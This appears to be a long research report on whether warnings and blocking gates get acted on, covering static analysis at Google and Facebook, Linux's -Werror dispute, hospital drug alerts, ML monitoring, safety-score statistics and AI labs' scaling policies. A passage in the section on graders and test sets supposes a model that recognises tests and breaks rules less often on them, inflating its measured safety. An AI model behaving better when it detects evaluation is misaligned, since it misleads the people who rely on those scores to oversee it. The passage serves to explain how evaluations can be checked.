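Better-designed studies of medical alerts also tend to find a benefit less often. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported that alerts improved prescribing. Of the 56 non-randomised studies, which compared periods or followed trends over time, 50 found a benefit, compared with 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Most of the studies also fell short of the reviewers' quality criteria. For example, only 12 of the non-randomised studies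 accounted for seasonal changes. This is a reason to be cautious about the before-and-after results from Facebook and Google, although a rise from almost nothing to 70% is so large that a substantial effect would remain even if the results were greatly overstated. None of the randomised trials tested passive alerts, which need no response and so are the closest equivalent to a compiler warning.

### Owners and deadlines

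Facebook's *Fix Fast* describes a programme that began in 2019 to speed up repairs. When a problem reaches released code, Facebook's systems usually assign it as a task to an engineer, who may already have hundreds. If that is the wrong person, the task is passed on to someone else. Tasks that had three or more owners spent close to half of their time being reassigned. Facebook added an "I'm not the right owner" button, which makes the software choose the next most likely person and improves its later choices.

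The figure applies only to tasks that had changed hands at least twice, so the typical delay is probably shorter, and Facebook does not report how much time the button saved. Finding the right owner removes a delay but doesn't give that person a reason to act. Infer's nightly reports went to the developers who seemed best placed to fix the problems, and nearly all went unanswered.

Facebook therefore also looked at which automated reports led to "meaningful action", such as a comment from a person or a code change attached to the task. It removed sources whose reports rarely did. For one system that detects declines in performance, this and better detection raised the share of tasks with meaningful action by 20% in a year. The measure is stricter than Tricorder's clicks because ignored tasks count against the tool that created them.

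There is even less evidence on deadlines. The closest thing to a test was a week in 2009 when Google engineers set aside time for FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 42% of the warnings, but there was no comparison group to show how many they would have reviewed anyway. The week also did little to get engineers to fix warnings they thought unimportant.

Code review gives a warning an owner and a natural deadline, because the author of the change is responsible for its faults and usually wants approval soon. This may explain much of the success of warnings in code review, but neither Facebook nor Google tried giving warnings an owner and a deadline without code review's other advantages.

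### Using AI to filter warnings

Language models can now do some of the checking that makes false alarms so time-consuming. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* tested several methods on the 433 warnings from Tencent, of which 328 were false. Tencent's developers check every warning by hand, which takes 10 to 20 minutes each, or 72 to 144 hours for the whole set. The best methods combined a language model with static analysis and removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings while keeping most of the real ones. The methods tested cost between a tenth of a cent and 12 cents per warning.

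If such a filter kept all 105 real bugs, between 7 and 20 false warnings would remain. Real bugs would make up 84% to 94% of warnings, up from 24%, and checking the warnings would take 19 to 42 hours. At 94%, the tool would meet Google's 10% limit if developers acted on every real bug. An imperfect filter would also hide some real bugs from developers.

The Tencent data covers three types of fault, which together made up 86% of the recorded warnings. The experiment measured whether the models sorted past warnings correctly, not whether developers acted on more of the remaining ones. Tencent requires developers to review the warnings, so a filter there mainly saves time. A filter on an advisory system would have to earn the trust of developers who are free to ignore it. The hospital results suggest that earning this trust could take longer than improving the accuracy.

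### Strength of the evidence

The table rates each design choice by how well the evidence isolates its effect on whether people act.

| Design choice | Best evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show the warning during code review | Infer's fix rate rose from near zero to over 70% | Moderate: very large effect, but several things changed at once |
| Keep effective false positives low | Google dropped its noisy FindBugs comments, while developers widely used Tricorder (Sadowski and colleagues) | Moderate: consistent history, no controlled comparison |
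| Let developers report bad warnings | One check's author used clicks and bug reports to find and fix a fault (Sadowski and colleagues) | Moderate for improving checks, weak for getting faults fixed |
| Suggest a fix | Authors applied about 3,000 a day (*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*) | Weak: no comparison with warnings that lacked one |
| Report only new warnings | Mixing old and new warnings put developers off Google's dashboard (*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*) | Weak: nobody tested it separately |
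| Write clearer messages | One rewording ended weekly complaints; readers rated some reports much higher (Umann and Porkoláb) | Good for understanding, weak for fixing |
| Interrupt people only for severe problems | Acceptance of mid-level alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5% when a hospital stopped doing so (Wright and colleagues) | Moderate: the timing and the override procedure also changed |
| Remove less severe alerts from a noisy system | Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7% (Wright and colleagues) | Moderate: two hospitals found small gains |
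| Name an owner | Reassignment took close to half the time of tasks with three or more owners (Facebook) | Weak: developers ignored Infer's nightly reports, which had owners |
| Set a deadline | Google's engineers fixed 640 of 3,954 warnings they reviewed in a week (*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*) | Very weak: no comparison |
| Filter warnings with AI | The best methods removed 94% to 98% of false warnings (*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*) | Good for accuracy, none for developers' behaviour |

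## Does it help to make a warning block the release?

Blocking the release gets more warnings acted on, because people can ignore even a well-designed advisory warning. But it also stops work when the warning is wrong. Blocking is mainly useful for checks that rarely raise false alarms and for faults that people would otherwise let through.

### How Google turns a warning into an error

By January 2018, Google's C++ and Java builds showed no compiler warnings by default. Google's Clang compiler team had found that developers ignored warnings, so Google now reports a problem either as a compiler error or as a comment in code review.

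The Clang team removed every existing case of a problem before blocking new ones, because an error that suddenly broke thousands of builds would cause chaos. Another team copied the method for Java in a tool called Error Prone. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes its first check, which catches a mistake in calls to `checkNotNull`, a Java function that stops a program if a value is missing. The function takes the value first and an error message second. If a programmer swaps them, it tests the message, which is never missing, so the test always passes.

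The Error Prone team wrote a check for the swapped order, ran it over the whole code base, and generated a fix for each case it found. Another tool, Rosie, split the fixes into small changes, each affecting one project, then tested them and sent them to the teams that owned the code. Rosie committed each change once the owners approved it. When no cases remained, the Error Prone team made the check a compiler error, which could then stop only someone who had just written the mistake.

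Google surveyed developers who had received such corrections, and 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% objected, complaining of "busywork". Few developers thought the problems in checked-in code were real, so the reason they didn't mind the corrections is probably that approving one took little effort.

A check must meet four conditions before Google lets it stop a build:

- Developers can easily understand the message.
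- They can easily fix the problem, if possible by applying a correction that comes with the error.
- The check produces no effective false positives and never stops the build for correct code.
- It reports only errors in what the code does, not matters of style or good practice.

Tricorder's review comments, by contrast, can include up to 10% effective false positives. The compiler's stricter conditions exclude checks for some serious problems. If fixing a fault means restructuring a program, Google can't fix every existing case automatically, so it reports new cases in review instead. Google's engineers also found that flagging minor problems at compile time interferes with debugging, for example when a developer temporarily disables a block of code and the compiler flags it as unreachable.

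Google's engineers consider the compiler checks effective. By January 2018, 162 people had contributed 733 checks to Error Prone. One check catches the kind of date-formatting mistake that caused a large Twitter outage in 2014. But Google did not compare the results with those from a similar code base where the checks did not produce compiler errors. Few organisations also have Google's advantages of a single code base, a single build system and tools that can edit everybody's code.

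### Linux tries it in 2021

Linux has none of these advantages. Its developers build the kernel, the core of the operating system, with many compiler versions, for many kinds of processor and with a huge number of possible settings, so nobody can test every combination.

On 5 September 2021, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, made GCC's `-Werror` option the default for every build. He explained in *Enable '-Werror' by default for all kernel builds* (Torvalds, 2021) that he kept his own builds free of warnings, but automated build systems elsewhere did not necessarily report them, so people kept sending him code that produced warnings. Anyone with a particular problem could switch the option off.

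Two days later, Nick Desaulniers, a Google engineer who worked on building Linux with Clang, asked him to undo the change. In *Revert "Enable '-Werror' by default for all kernel builds"*, Desaulniers (2021) wrote that nearly all of his group's CI was failing. In his view, `-Werror` works well when a code base has no warnings in any configuration and the compiler never changes, and neither was true of Linux. New compiler versions add warnings, and developers under pressure may disable a warning instead of fixing its cause. He also doubted that errors would change developers' habits, because a developer who never builds a configuration can ignore an error there as easily as a warning.

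Other kernel developers described work that the change had delayed. Marco Elver, also at Google, had to switch the option off on some machines running syzbot, which feeds the kernel unusual inputs to find bugs. He argued that a trivial warning about an unused variable in one part of the kernel should not halt the search for serious memory errors everywhere else. Mark Brown pointed out that testers often trace a fault to the change that introduced it by trying successive versions of the kernel. They have to skip any version that doesn't build.

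Torvalds refused to undo the change. He replied that "I have thousands of warnings" was exactly the situation he wanted to end. Elver then proposed a compromise, which Torvalds called reasonable four minutes later. Elver (2021), in *kbuild*, limited the default to builds with the `COMPILE_TEST` setting, which people use to check that code compiles. Other builds went back to showing warnings without failing, unless someone turned the option on. Elver expected that distributors and people running tests would have switched it off anyway.

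The episode still got faults fixed. On 13 September, Torvalds wrote that he had looked at many of the warnings that had become errors and that all but one were valid. The exception had exposed a compiler bug. He argued that "not making them fatal clearly just means that they'll stay around forever". According to Phoronix's *Linux 5.15-rc2 Released With Many Fixes, Addressing Issues Raised By "-Werror"*, he spent much of the following week on these problems, including one that affected an old DEC Alpha computer. This is good evidence that blocking draws attention to neglected warnings, but weaker evidence that fixing them was worth the effort, since nobody counted the faults or estimated how many users they affected.

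### Do projects that block have better code?

*The Impact of Compiler Warnings on Code Quality in C++ Projects*, a 2023 master's thesis by Johansson and Holmberg, comes closest to measuring how `-Werror` affects code quality. Johansson and Holmberg sorted 127 popular C++ projects on GitHub by the compiler warnings each project had switched on, then measured each project's quality with SonarCloud, an online analysis service.

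The most useful comparison is between projects that turned on the same three groups of warnings, `-Wall`, `-Wextra` and `-Wpedantic`, with and without `-Werror`. The table gives the estimated averages per 1,000 lines of code for both, and for projects that used none of these groups.

| Problem found by SonarCloud | No warning groups | Three groups, advisory | Three groups, treated as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
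| Bugs | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Critical issues | 23.97 | 16.12 | 11.89 |
| Code smells, without two extreme projects | 73.83 | 55.44 | 44.20 |
| Duplicated lines | 116.38 | 112.75 | 58.28 |

Projects that treated warnings as errors had about a quarter fewer critical issues than projects that left the same warnings non-blocking, but slightly more bugs. Even the difference in critical issues is uncertain, because the two groups' 90% credible intervals overlap. Each interval is the range that has a 90% probability of containing the group's true average, according to the statistical model. It runs from 7.1 to 16.7 for projects that treated warnings as errors and from 10.4 to 21.9 for the others.

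Johansson and Holmberg suggest that developers ignore warnings until something forces them to act. The last row of the table points to another explanation, because the projects that used `-Werror` also had about half as much duplicated code, which compilers do not warn about. Teams that care about quality may review code more carefully, use more tools and also choose strict compiler settings. If so, their code would be better even without `-Werror`. Clean code could also be the reason a project uses `-Werror`, because a project with few warnings can switch it on quickly, while one with thousands would first have to fix them.

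SonarCloud is a static-analysis tool, so the "bugs" it reports are warnings, not confirmed failures. SonarQube uses the same analysis engine, and a study of 21 Java projects cited in the thesis found that the issues SonarQube labelled as bugs rarely indicated faulty code. Johansson and Holmberg also could not test whether blocking helps with a looser set of warnings, because only three projects combined `-Werror` with `-Wall` alone.

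The thesis recommends enabling strict warnings and treating them as errors, but it makes no causal claim. The conference paper that followed, *The Impact of Compiler Warnings on Code Quality in C++ Projects* (Johansson, Holmberg and colleagues, 2024), concluded that warnings correlate with higher quality and may cause it, but that a project's quality culture probably matters more. The thesis proposes a better test, which is to build the same system twice, with and without the warnings.

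### A randomised trial in two hospitals

Medicine has the kind of experiment that software lacks. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed dangerously. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania called this one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter", so an alert about it is much less likely than most to waste a doctor's time.

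From August 2006 to February 2007, Strom and his colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In one group, the ordering software stopped anyone who tried to prescribe both drugs. Clinicians could get past this "nearly hard stop" only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed the combination. The other group kept the existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

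Clinicians gave up the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the blocked group and 20 of 148 (14%) in the comparison group. The researchers counted an order as given up if the clinician did not enter it again within ten minutes. This may exaggerate the difference, because the count would miss an order that a pharmacist persuaded a doctor to drop an hour later. But the gap is large, and the researchers assigned clinicians at random, so differences in how careful the clinicians were probably don't explain it.

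The university's review board stopped the trial after six months. The block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately; two needed warfarin and two needed the antibiotic. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, said none of the four was harmed. The board had originally refused to approve the study because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

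At the comparison group's rate, clinicians in the blocked group would have given up about 26 orders instead of 111. The block therefore prevented about 85 risky combinations and caused four known delays, or one delay for every 21 combinations prevented. Most of those 85 patients would probably not have bled, and a delay can be fatal to a patient who urgently needs treatment. The trial was too small to measure either outcome, so it is unclear whether the block did more good than harm.

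### When blocking pays

Whether to block depends on how often the warning is right, how often people would act on it anyway, and what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the share of alarms that are true, and a the share of true warnings that people already act on without a block. L is the loss avoided when somebody acts on a true warning, and D is the cost of stopping work for a false one. Blocking pays when

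p × (1 − a) × L > (1 − p) × D

The left side is the average gain per alarm, since a block adds something only when the warning is true and people would have ignored it. The right side is the average cost of false stops. Solving for p gives the break-even share of true alarms:

p = D ÷ (D + (1 − a) × L)

Suppose a missed fault wastes 40 hours and a false stop wastes two. If everyone ignores the advisory warning, blocking saves time when more than about 5% of warnings are true (2 ÷ 42). If people already act on 95% of true warnings, that threshold rises to 50% (2 ÷ 4), because blocking catches few additional faults.

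These numbers only illustrate the rule. With the same time estimates, blocking is worthwhile under the rule for the earlier check, whose alarms were true 14% of the time, as long as developers act on fewer than about 69% of its true warnings. Most of its stops would be false, but for each fault caught, blocking would lose about 12 hours to false stops and save 40 hours.

The rule assumes that a block makes people act on every true warning. In the hospital trial, clinicians overrode 43% of the stops. If a block raised the share of true warnings acted on from 14% to only 57%, the break-even point in the example would be about 10%, not 5%. Developers would probably bypass a gate that was wrong so often even more than the clinicians did.

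D can also be much larger than two hours, because a false compiler error in shared code stops everyone who builds it. For example, if 90% of a check's alarms are true and developers already fix 95% of the true ones, blocking saves 1.8 hours per alarm and loses 0.2, so it is worthwhile. If each false stop delays ten people for two hours each, the loss rises to 2 hours per alarm, which is more than blocking saves. This may be why Google allows no false positives in compiler errors but accepts some in review comments.

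The size of L matters just as much. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite a 2002 estimate that a bug serious enough for a Microsoft security bulletin costs about $100,000 to fix. At $100 an hour, that is 1,000 hours, so the break-even point would be 0.2% for a warning that everybody ignores. They also describe a large code base whose developers had switched off warnings about integers. About 20% of the hidden warnings involved conditions that an attacker might exploit. At that rate, if each false stop took two hours, blocking would be worthwhile if the average loss avoided were more than eight hours.

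The rule also leaves out the work of fixing true warnings and the risk of fixing them badly. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database program, found that they had introduced more bugs while trying to make it compile without warnings than static analysis had found. The Debian maintainers' change to OpenSSL is a worse example, and a gate would have put more pressure on them to make it. Teams rarely know a or L before they have tried a check, so the rule is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for making the decision.

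### Warn first, block later

A team can have a check only warn people while they are writing code, then block them when they try to merge or release it. *Rethinking errors, warnings, and lints*, an essay by a former Google engineer, recommends that whenever a tool only warns about a problem at one stage, a later stage should block on it. For example, the compiler for the Go programming language won't build a program that loads a library it doesn't use. This keeps finished code tidy but annoys programmers who add and remove a logging library while debugging, so the essay suggests allowing unused libraries until the programmer commits the code.

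The delay can also last for years. For many versions, GCC only warned about several outdated habits in C, such as calling undeclared functions. According to GCC's guide to version 14, programmers easily ignored these warnings, which led to bugs that were hard to diagnose. Version 14 turned them into errors after years of warnings alone had not gotten the code fixed.

People who prepared for the block did more of the work. Before GCC 14 came out, developers of Fedora, a version of Linux that bundles thousands of programs, began repairing the ones that would fail to build. According to *Update on GCC 14 C type safety changes/warnings as errors*, they fixed or worked around problems from two of the warnings in about 860 packages. They sent the fixes to the original projects where they could, but some no longer had anyone to receive them. In *More C type errors by default for GCC 14*, Weimer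 (2023) wrote that most packages needed only a few changes and that the maintainers who responded rarely objected. He was answering Thomas Koenig, who had said of a similar move in the Fortran language that using errors as a "crowbar" to change people's behaviour had at least partly failed.

A team with no one to repair old code can block new warnings and leave the existing ones. Steven Rostedt, a kernel developer, told the Linux mailing list that his testing tool compares each build with a baseline and fails any build with a new warning. The physics project described in *RSE of a Quantum Transport Code and its Effects* accepts only code without warnings. While cleaning up its code, the project found at least two defects, including a counter that the program never updated. Johansson and Holmberg suggest that teams gradually turn more warnings into errors.

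### Block, but record the exceptions

Almost every gate needs an override, and the override's design affects whether people fix the problem or avoid the gate. In Linux, the override was a setting that turned off `-Werror` for a whole build. Someone who used it to get past one bad warning could lose protection from all the others and forget to turn `-Werror` back on. Segher Boessenkool, who routinely disabled such errors to test new compilers, proposed an option that applied to a single command, so that nobody could leave it on by accident.

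Other overrides leave no sign that anybody made an exception. Weimer mentioned an "ugly escape hatch" for undeclared functions, in which the programmer writes a declaration by hand next to the call. The program then compiles, but if the declared type is wrong, the fault remains and the compiler may no longer report it.

The former Google engineer recommends suppressing a warning with a comment beside the code that gives the reason. When a team introduces a check whose violations it cannot fix automatically, it can add such a comment to every existing case and block only new ones. When asked to approve a comment, the code's owner sometimes replies that the check has found a real bug. The comments also give the team a list of cases to work through, though many suppressions outlive their purpose and some hide new faults. The engineer once thought developers should be free to ignore uncertain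 checks, but came to believe that this leaves the next person to judge the same warning again.

An override also has to be quick enough for emergencies. The Philadelphia hospitals made theirs inconvenient on purpose, which probably helped stop unnecessary prescriptions but also contributed to the four delays. They later replaced the block with a call from a pharmacist, who discusses whether to change the prescription. About 300 patients a year still receive both drugs, some for good reason, such as patients with HIV.

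Recorded reasons can also show whether a gate is worth keeping. If developers override a check 40 times in 100 and a reviewer finds that 30 of those exceptions were justified, at least 30% of its alarms were false stops. The team can use that figure to estimate p instead of guessing. Linux's developers could not do this in 2021, because a tester who switched `-Werror` off did not have to report which warning had caused the problem.

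## How do teams treat the warnings that machine-learning pipelines produce?

Teams that run machine-learning models ignore or silence many of the automatic warnings about them, mainly because most of the warnings need no action. Engineers described this in interviews in 2022, and studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it continues. Teams that build products on large language models (LLMs), such as chatbots, report that they can see a bad score and still not know what to change. Safety scores can also move by a percentage point through chance.

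### Warnings in a machine-learning pipeline

A machine-learning model learns patterns from data, and many companies retrain their models every few hours or days as new data arrives. An online shop might use thousands of inputs, called features, such as a customer's age and number of recent visits, to predict what the customer will buy.

A data-validation alert means that the incoming data looks wrong, for example because an age is negative or a column is suddenly half empty. A drift alarm means that new data differs statistically from the model's training data, perhaps because customers are now older on average. A score drop means that a new version of the model does worse than the current one on examples with known answers.

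Any of these warnings can be correct but unimportant. For example, a public holiday can trigger a drift alarm without making the predictions worse, and a broken data column may be one the model barely uses.

### Alert fatigue in 2022

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who ran models for uses such as self-driving cars, banking and advertising. When discussing data errors, the engineers complained most often about false alarms. Engineers often set an alert on every input and output column, so some alerts will almost always be firing.

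"You typically ignore most alerts," one engineer said, estimating that 90% needed no immediate action. The engineer could remember only one alert in years that had justified getting up in the night. Ignoring most alerts was reasonable on that record, but an engineer who ignores alerts may not find out which ones mattered.

At another company, engineers took turns being on call in pairs, because newcomers could not tell which alerts to act on. The company had also built a model that tracked how on-call engineers responded to alerts. It might show them that an alert had fired 1,000 times and that people had ignored it 45% of the time. This resembles Google's use of clicks to find bad checks, but it also counts ignored alerts.

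Alerts are harder to check in machine-learning pipelines than in ordinary software, where a developer can read the line of code that triggered a compiler warning. Teams often learn only later whether a model's predictions were right. An engineer at a finance company had to wait at least two weeks to find out, and sometimes never did. Until then, nobody could tell whether a drift alarm was correct.

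Engineers worried less about gradual drift than one might expect from the number of drift alarms, because frequent retraining usually dealt with it. They took drops in a model's evaluation score more seriously. Many of their companies released a new model in stages, starting with a small share of users, and checked the results at each stage. One engineer's company had a standard evaluation procedure and would rather hold a model back than release a bad one. At another company, each engineer had used a slightly different copy of the evaluation code, so differences in the code could cause a score to drop.

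The researchers recruited people through their own networks and open calls, so the interviews cannot show how common any of this was. None of the 18 interviewees said their company had found a good way to decide when an alert should fire.

### Data alerts at Meta

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers at Meta received an alert whenever the share of filled-in values in a feature fell by more than 30%. So many of these alerts were false alarms that the engineers silenced them. Some got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method.

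Meta's models can have tens of thousands of features, so alerts on individual features are noisy. If each of 20,000 features raised a false alarm once in 10,000 days, engineers would still get two false alarms a day on average. Features also break in groups. One fault in recording how long people watch videos could damage separate features for watching one, two and five seconds, and each would raise its own alert.

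The researchers' replacement, called GATE, groups related features and calculates six statistics for each feature every day, such as its average and the share of filled-in values. It raises an alert if the day's results are far from those of the most similar earlier normal days. The researchers compared it with an earlier published method on about a month of data from each of two Instagram pipelines. They set each method to catch 90% of the days on which a model's performance fell, then measured precision, the share of alerts that were correct. Their best method's precision averaged 2.9 times the earlier method's on one pipeline and 1.3 times on the other. GATE's average improvement was 2.1 times.

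These are ratios, so a doubling could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. The second pipeline's models failed on 44% to 59% of days, depending on how large a drop counted as a failure. An alarm that sounded every day would have been right about half the time, which left little room for improvement. The first pipeline failed on 17% to 33% of days, or only five to ten days in the month, so one or two days could change the result considerably.

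The researchers also say that GATE reduced alert fatigue for on-call engineers. In one case, engineers had spent several days searching more than 10,000 features for the cause of a performance drop, and the group GATE ranked most suspicious pointed to a sound-related fault. The researchers did not report how many alerts engineers acted on before and after GATE was introduced, so the evidence that it improved accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it changed engineers' behaviour.

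Meta wanted precise alerts because it planned to use them to block retrained models. Blocking too often would leave an outdated model in service, and blocking too rarely would release a broken one. Checking the new model's test score was not enough, because a fault that corrupts the training data usually corrupts the test data too. The retrained model then passes its test but performs badly with real users.

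The problem also occurred outside Meta. Shankar and colleagues cite a 2021 case study by Lwakatare and colleagues in which most engineering teams ignored data-validation alerts. The alerts did not show which rows or columns were broken.

### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies of conventional models describe much the same situation. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations, mostly in finance and online retail. They rated four of the groups as early-stage, defined as manual work with basic tracking that teams rarely act on. The ratings relied partly on self-reports, and two of the four groups came from the same bank.

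Even organisations with more monitoring complained of false alarms. One team had partly solved this by acting only when several signals changed together, for example when a feature had more missing values and the model's predictions also changed. Others relied on people to notice problems. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. The same group had once taken a few months to notice that a faulty filter was excluding a quarter of its data.

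*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports a simulation of 30 days of continuous monitoring. The population stability index, a common measure of drift, often gave false alarms when a batch of data had fewer than about 200 records. A stricter statistical rule reduced the false alarms but also missed more real changes.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 research papers, company pages and other sources. Software now does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do most of the investigating. Thirty sources reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills, and only ten offered anything to help. Alert fatigue remains an open problem, even though 19 sources proposed ways to set or improve alerts.

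The review also found little evidence on whether monitoring works. Of 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in a live system. For LLMs and other generative AI, most of the evidence is vendors' claims. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that a system can now produce warnings about fairness, policy and privacy as well as the older kinds, and that repeated alerts with no clear response can lead teams to switch monitoring off.

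Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who mostly built products on other companies' LLMs (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Seventeen had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. A chatbot's low score could come from its instructions, the model, the documents it retrieved or several settings, and the score did not show which.

One participant had asked colleagues what they would do if their product scored 0.5 on how well its answers matched its source documents. The best answer was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another described teams that learned of a problem late, released the product anyway and never went back to fix it. Their teams lacked a threshold for acting on a score. These people did not doubt the scores, so more accurate warnings would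 not have helped much. The study deliberately looked beyond companies with large evaluation teams, so it provides little evidence about the major AI developers.

Many LLM teams may have few quality warnings to ignore. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations can reliably assess the quality of their systems' output in use, beyond error rates and response times. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) includes 20 case studies of agents, LLM-based programs that carry out tasks in several steps. In 15 of them, the team had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers, so it could not compare scores between versions. Teams relied instead on user feedback and on comparing versions with live users.

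People also did much of the checking. Of 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human reviewers and 52% used another model as a judge, often together. In several systems a person had to approve the agent's proposed action, so a reviewer could block individual actions even if no check could block the release. One team kept older models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break its agent. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, and practice may have changed since.

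### Sampling error in a safety score

Suppose a developer sends a model 2,000 test prompts and the model breaks the rules on 5% of them, or 100. Another 2,000 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. The usual size of this variation is the standard error, where p is the violation rate and n the number of prompts:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

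When the developer compares two models, both scores vary, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or about 0.7 points. At the usual 5% significance level, the scores must differ by about 1.4 points to count as significant. If the old model scores 5% and the new one 6%, the difference could easily be chance.

The change could also be real. If the true rate rose from 5% to 6%, a fifth more violations, this test would detect it only about 28% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 8,000 prompts per model. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce that number, because differences in difficulty between prompts then partly cancel out.

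Developers usually report many scores. If a team tracks 20 independent metrics and each has a 5% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if the new model is as safe as the old one. The chance is lower if the metrics tend to move together. If two of the 20 had really worsened by one point, only about 38% of flags would be real, using the earlier formula for true alarms.

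The team can use a stricter threshold, such as 5% divided by the number of metrics. This brings the chance of any false flag back to about 5%, but a score must then move by about 2.1 points to be flagged, so the team would detect a real one-point rise only about one time in 20. The drift simulation has the same trade-off. Using more prompts helps with both problems but costs more.

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports average safety scores from 52.4% to 86.2% across ten subject areas, yet no two models differed significantly after a correction for comparing all 190 pairs. Because the correction is strict and each model's score varied widely between subjects, even large gaps between averages could fail the test. The models may still differ in safety, but an average over ten very different subjects is a poor basis for ranking them.

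An LLM can also give different answers to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 times per prompt with different random settings. A single run agreed with the majority of the 20 on 92.5% of prompts, and using three runs raised this to 95%. The standard error above already allows for this randomness in the total score, where mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. The randomness matters more when a developer wants to know whether a particular failure has been fixed, because one good answer may be luck, like a single pass from a flaky test.

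*SafeLLM4SE* (2026) proposes a reporting standard for LLM evaluations in software engineering. The standard includes confidence intervals, suitable statistical tests and the size of each difference, and it bases the number of runs on the precision a team needs. It would help teams account for chance but not for faults in the measurement itself.

### Graders, test sets and models that recognise a test

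Developers often use another model to grade the answers, and the grader makes mistakes. If it catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, a model with a true violation rate of 5% will score 6.4%, even when tested on a million prompts. If an updated grader wrongly flags 3%, the score rises to about 7.4%, although the model being tested has not changed.

Grading errors can also hide a problem. A grader that catches only 60% of violations would give a model with a true rate of 8% a score of 4.8%, which passes a 5% limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a grader's noise and bias can invalidate a statistical claim that failures are below a safety threshold. Its method accounts for the grader's error rates and for the uncertainty in estimating them. Because of that uncertainty, the practical tests did noticeably worse than an ideal test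 that used the exact error rates.

Changing the test also changes the score. If a developer replaces 200 of the 2,000 prompts that the model handled well with harder ones on which it fails 20% of the time, the violation rate rises from 5% to 7%. A reader who sees only the two scores would think the model had become worse.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, argue that safety scores are comparable only if the scenarios, scoring rules, grader, sampling settings, number of repeat runs and the model that conducts the test conversations all stay the same. In their Norwegian-language tests, the choice of model under test explained about 52% of the variation in scores, more than any other factor. The scores clearly separated ordinary models from versions altered to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. A test can therefore reliably detect a large loss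 of safety and still be unreliable for a small change between versions.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with users. Suppose a model breaks the rules on 8% of ordinary requests but on only 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the test prompts, its measured rate of rule-breaking is 5%. If the next version recognises three-quarters of them, the rate falls to 3.5%, which would look like a statistically significant improvement even though users would see no change. Unlike a false alarm, this error gives nobody a reason to investigate. A developer could check for it by grading a sample of real conversations the same way and comparing the rates, after allowing for differences in what people ask.

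## Which safety measurements can stop an AI release, and which are only reported?

No safety score can stop a release on its own at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each company has set thresholds for a few dangerous abilities, but its own leaders judge whether a model has reached one and whether the safeguards are good enough. Reaching a threshold now usually leads the company to add safeguards or publish an analysis, and Anthropic has dropped an earlier promise to pause. Most other results in a system card have no threshold. Of the AI laws in the EU, California and New York, only the EU's lets a regulator have a model withdrawn.

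### Anthropic: from a pause to a report

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It matched levels of dangerous ability with the protections each would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. That made the policy a gate, because Anthropic had to stop if it got a dangerous test result and lacked an adequate safeguard.

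Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage, and one for AI systems that automate research. It has no threshold for hacking ability.

For each threshold, Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry list "unilaterally". The two lists differ most on models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic thinks developers should protect such models even against well-funded attackers, which would probably require security close to SL4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for defending against state hackers. Its own plan is to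 extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting biological threats early.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it rewrote the policy. The argument is plausible, but it applies to almost any burdensome safety rule that one company adopts alone, and the change removes the one feature that made the thresholds binding.

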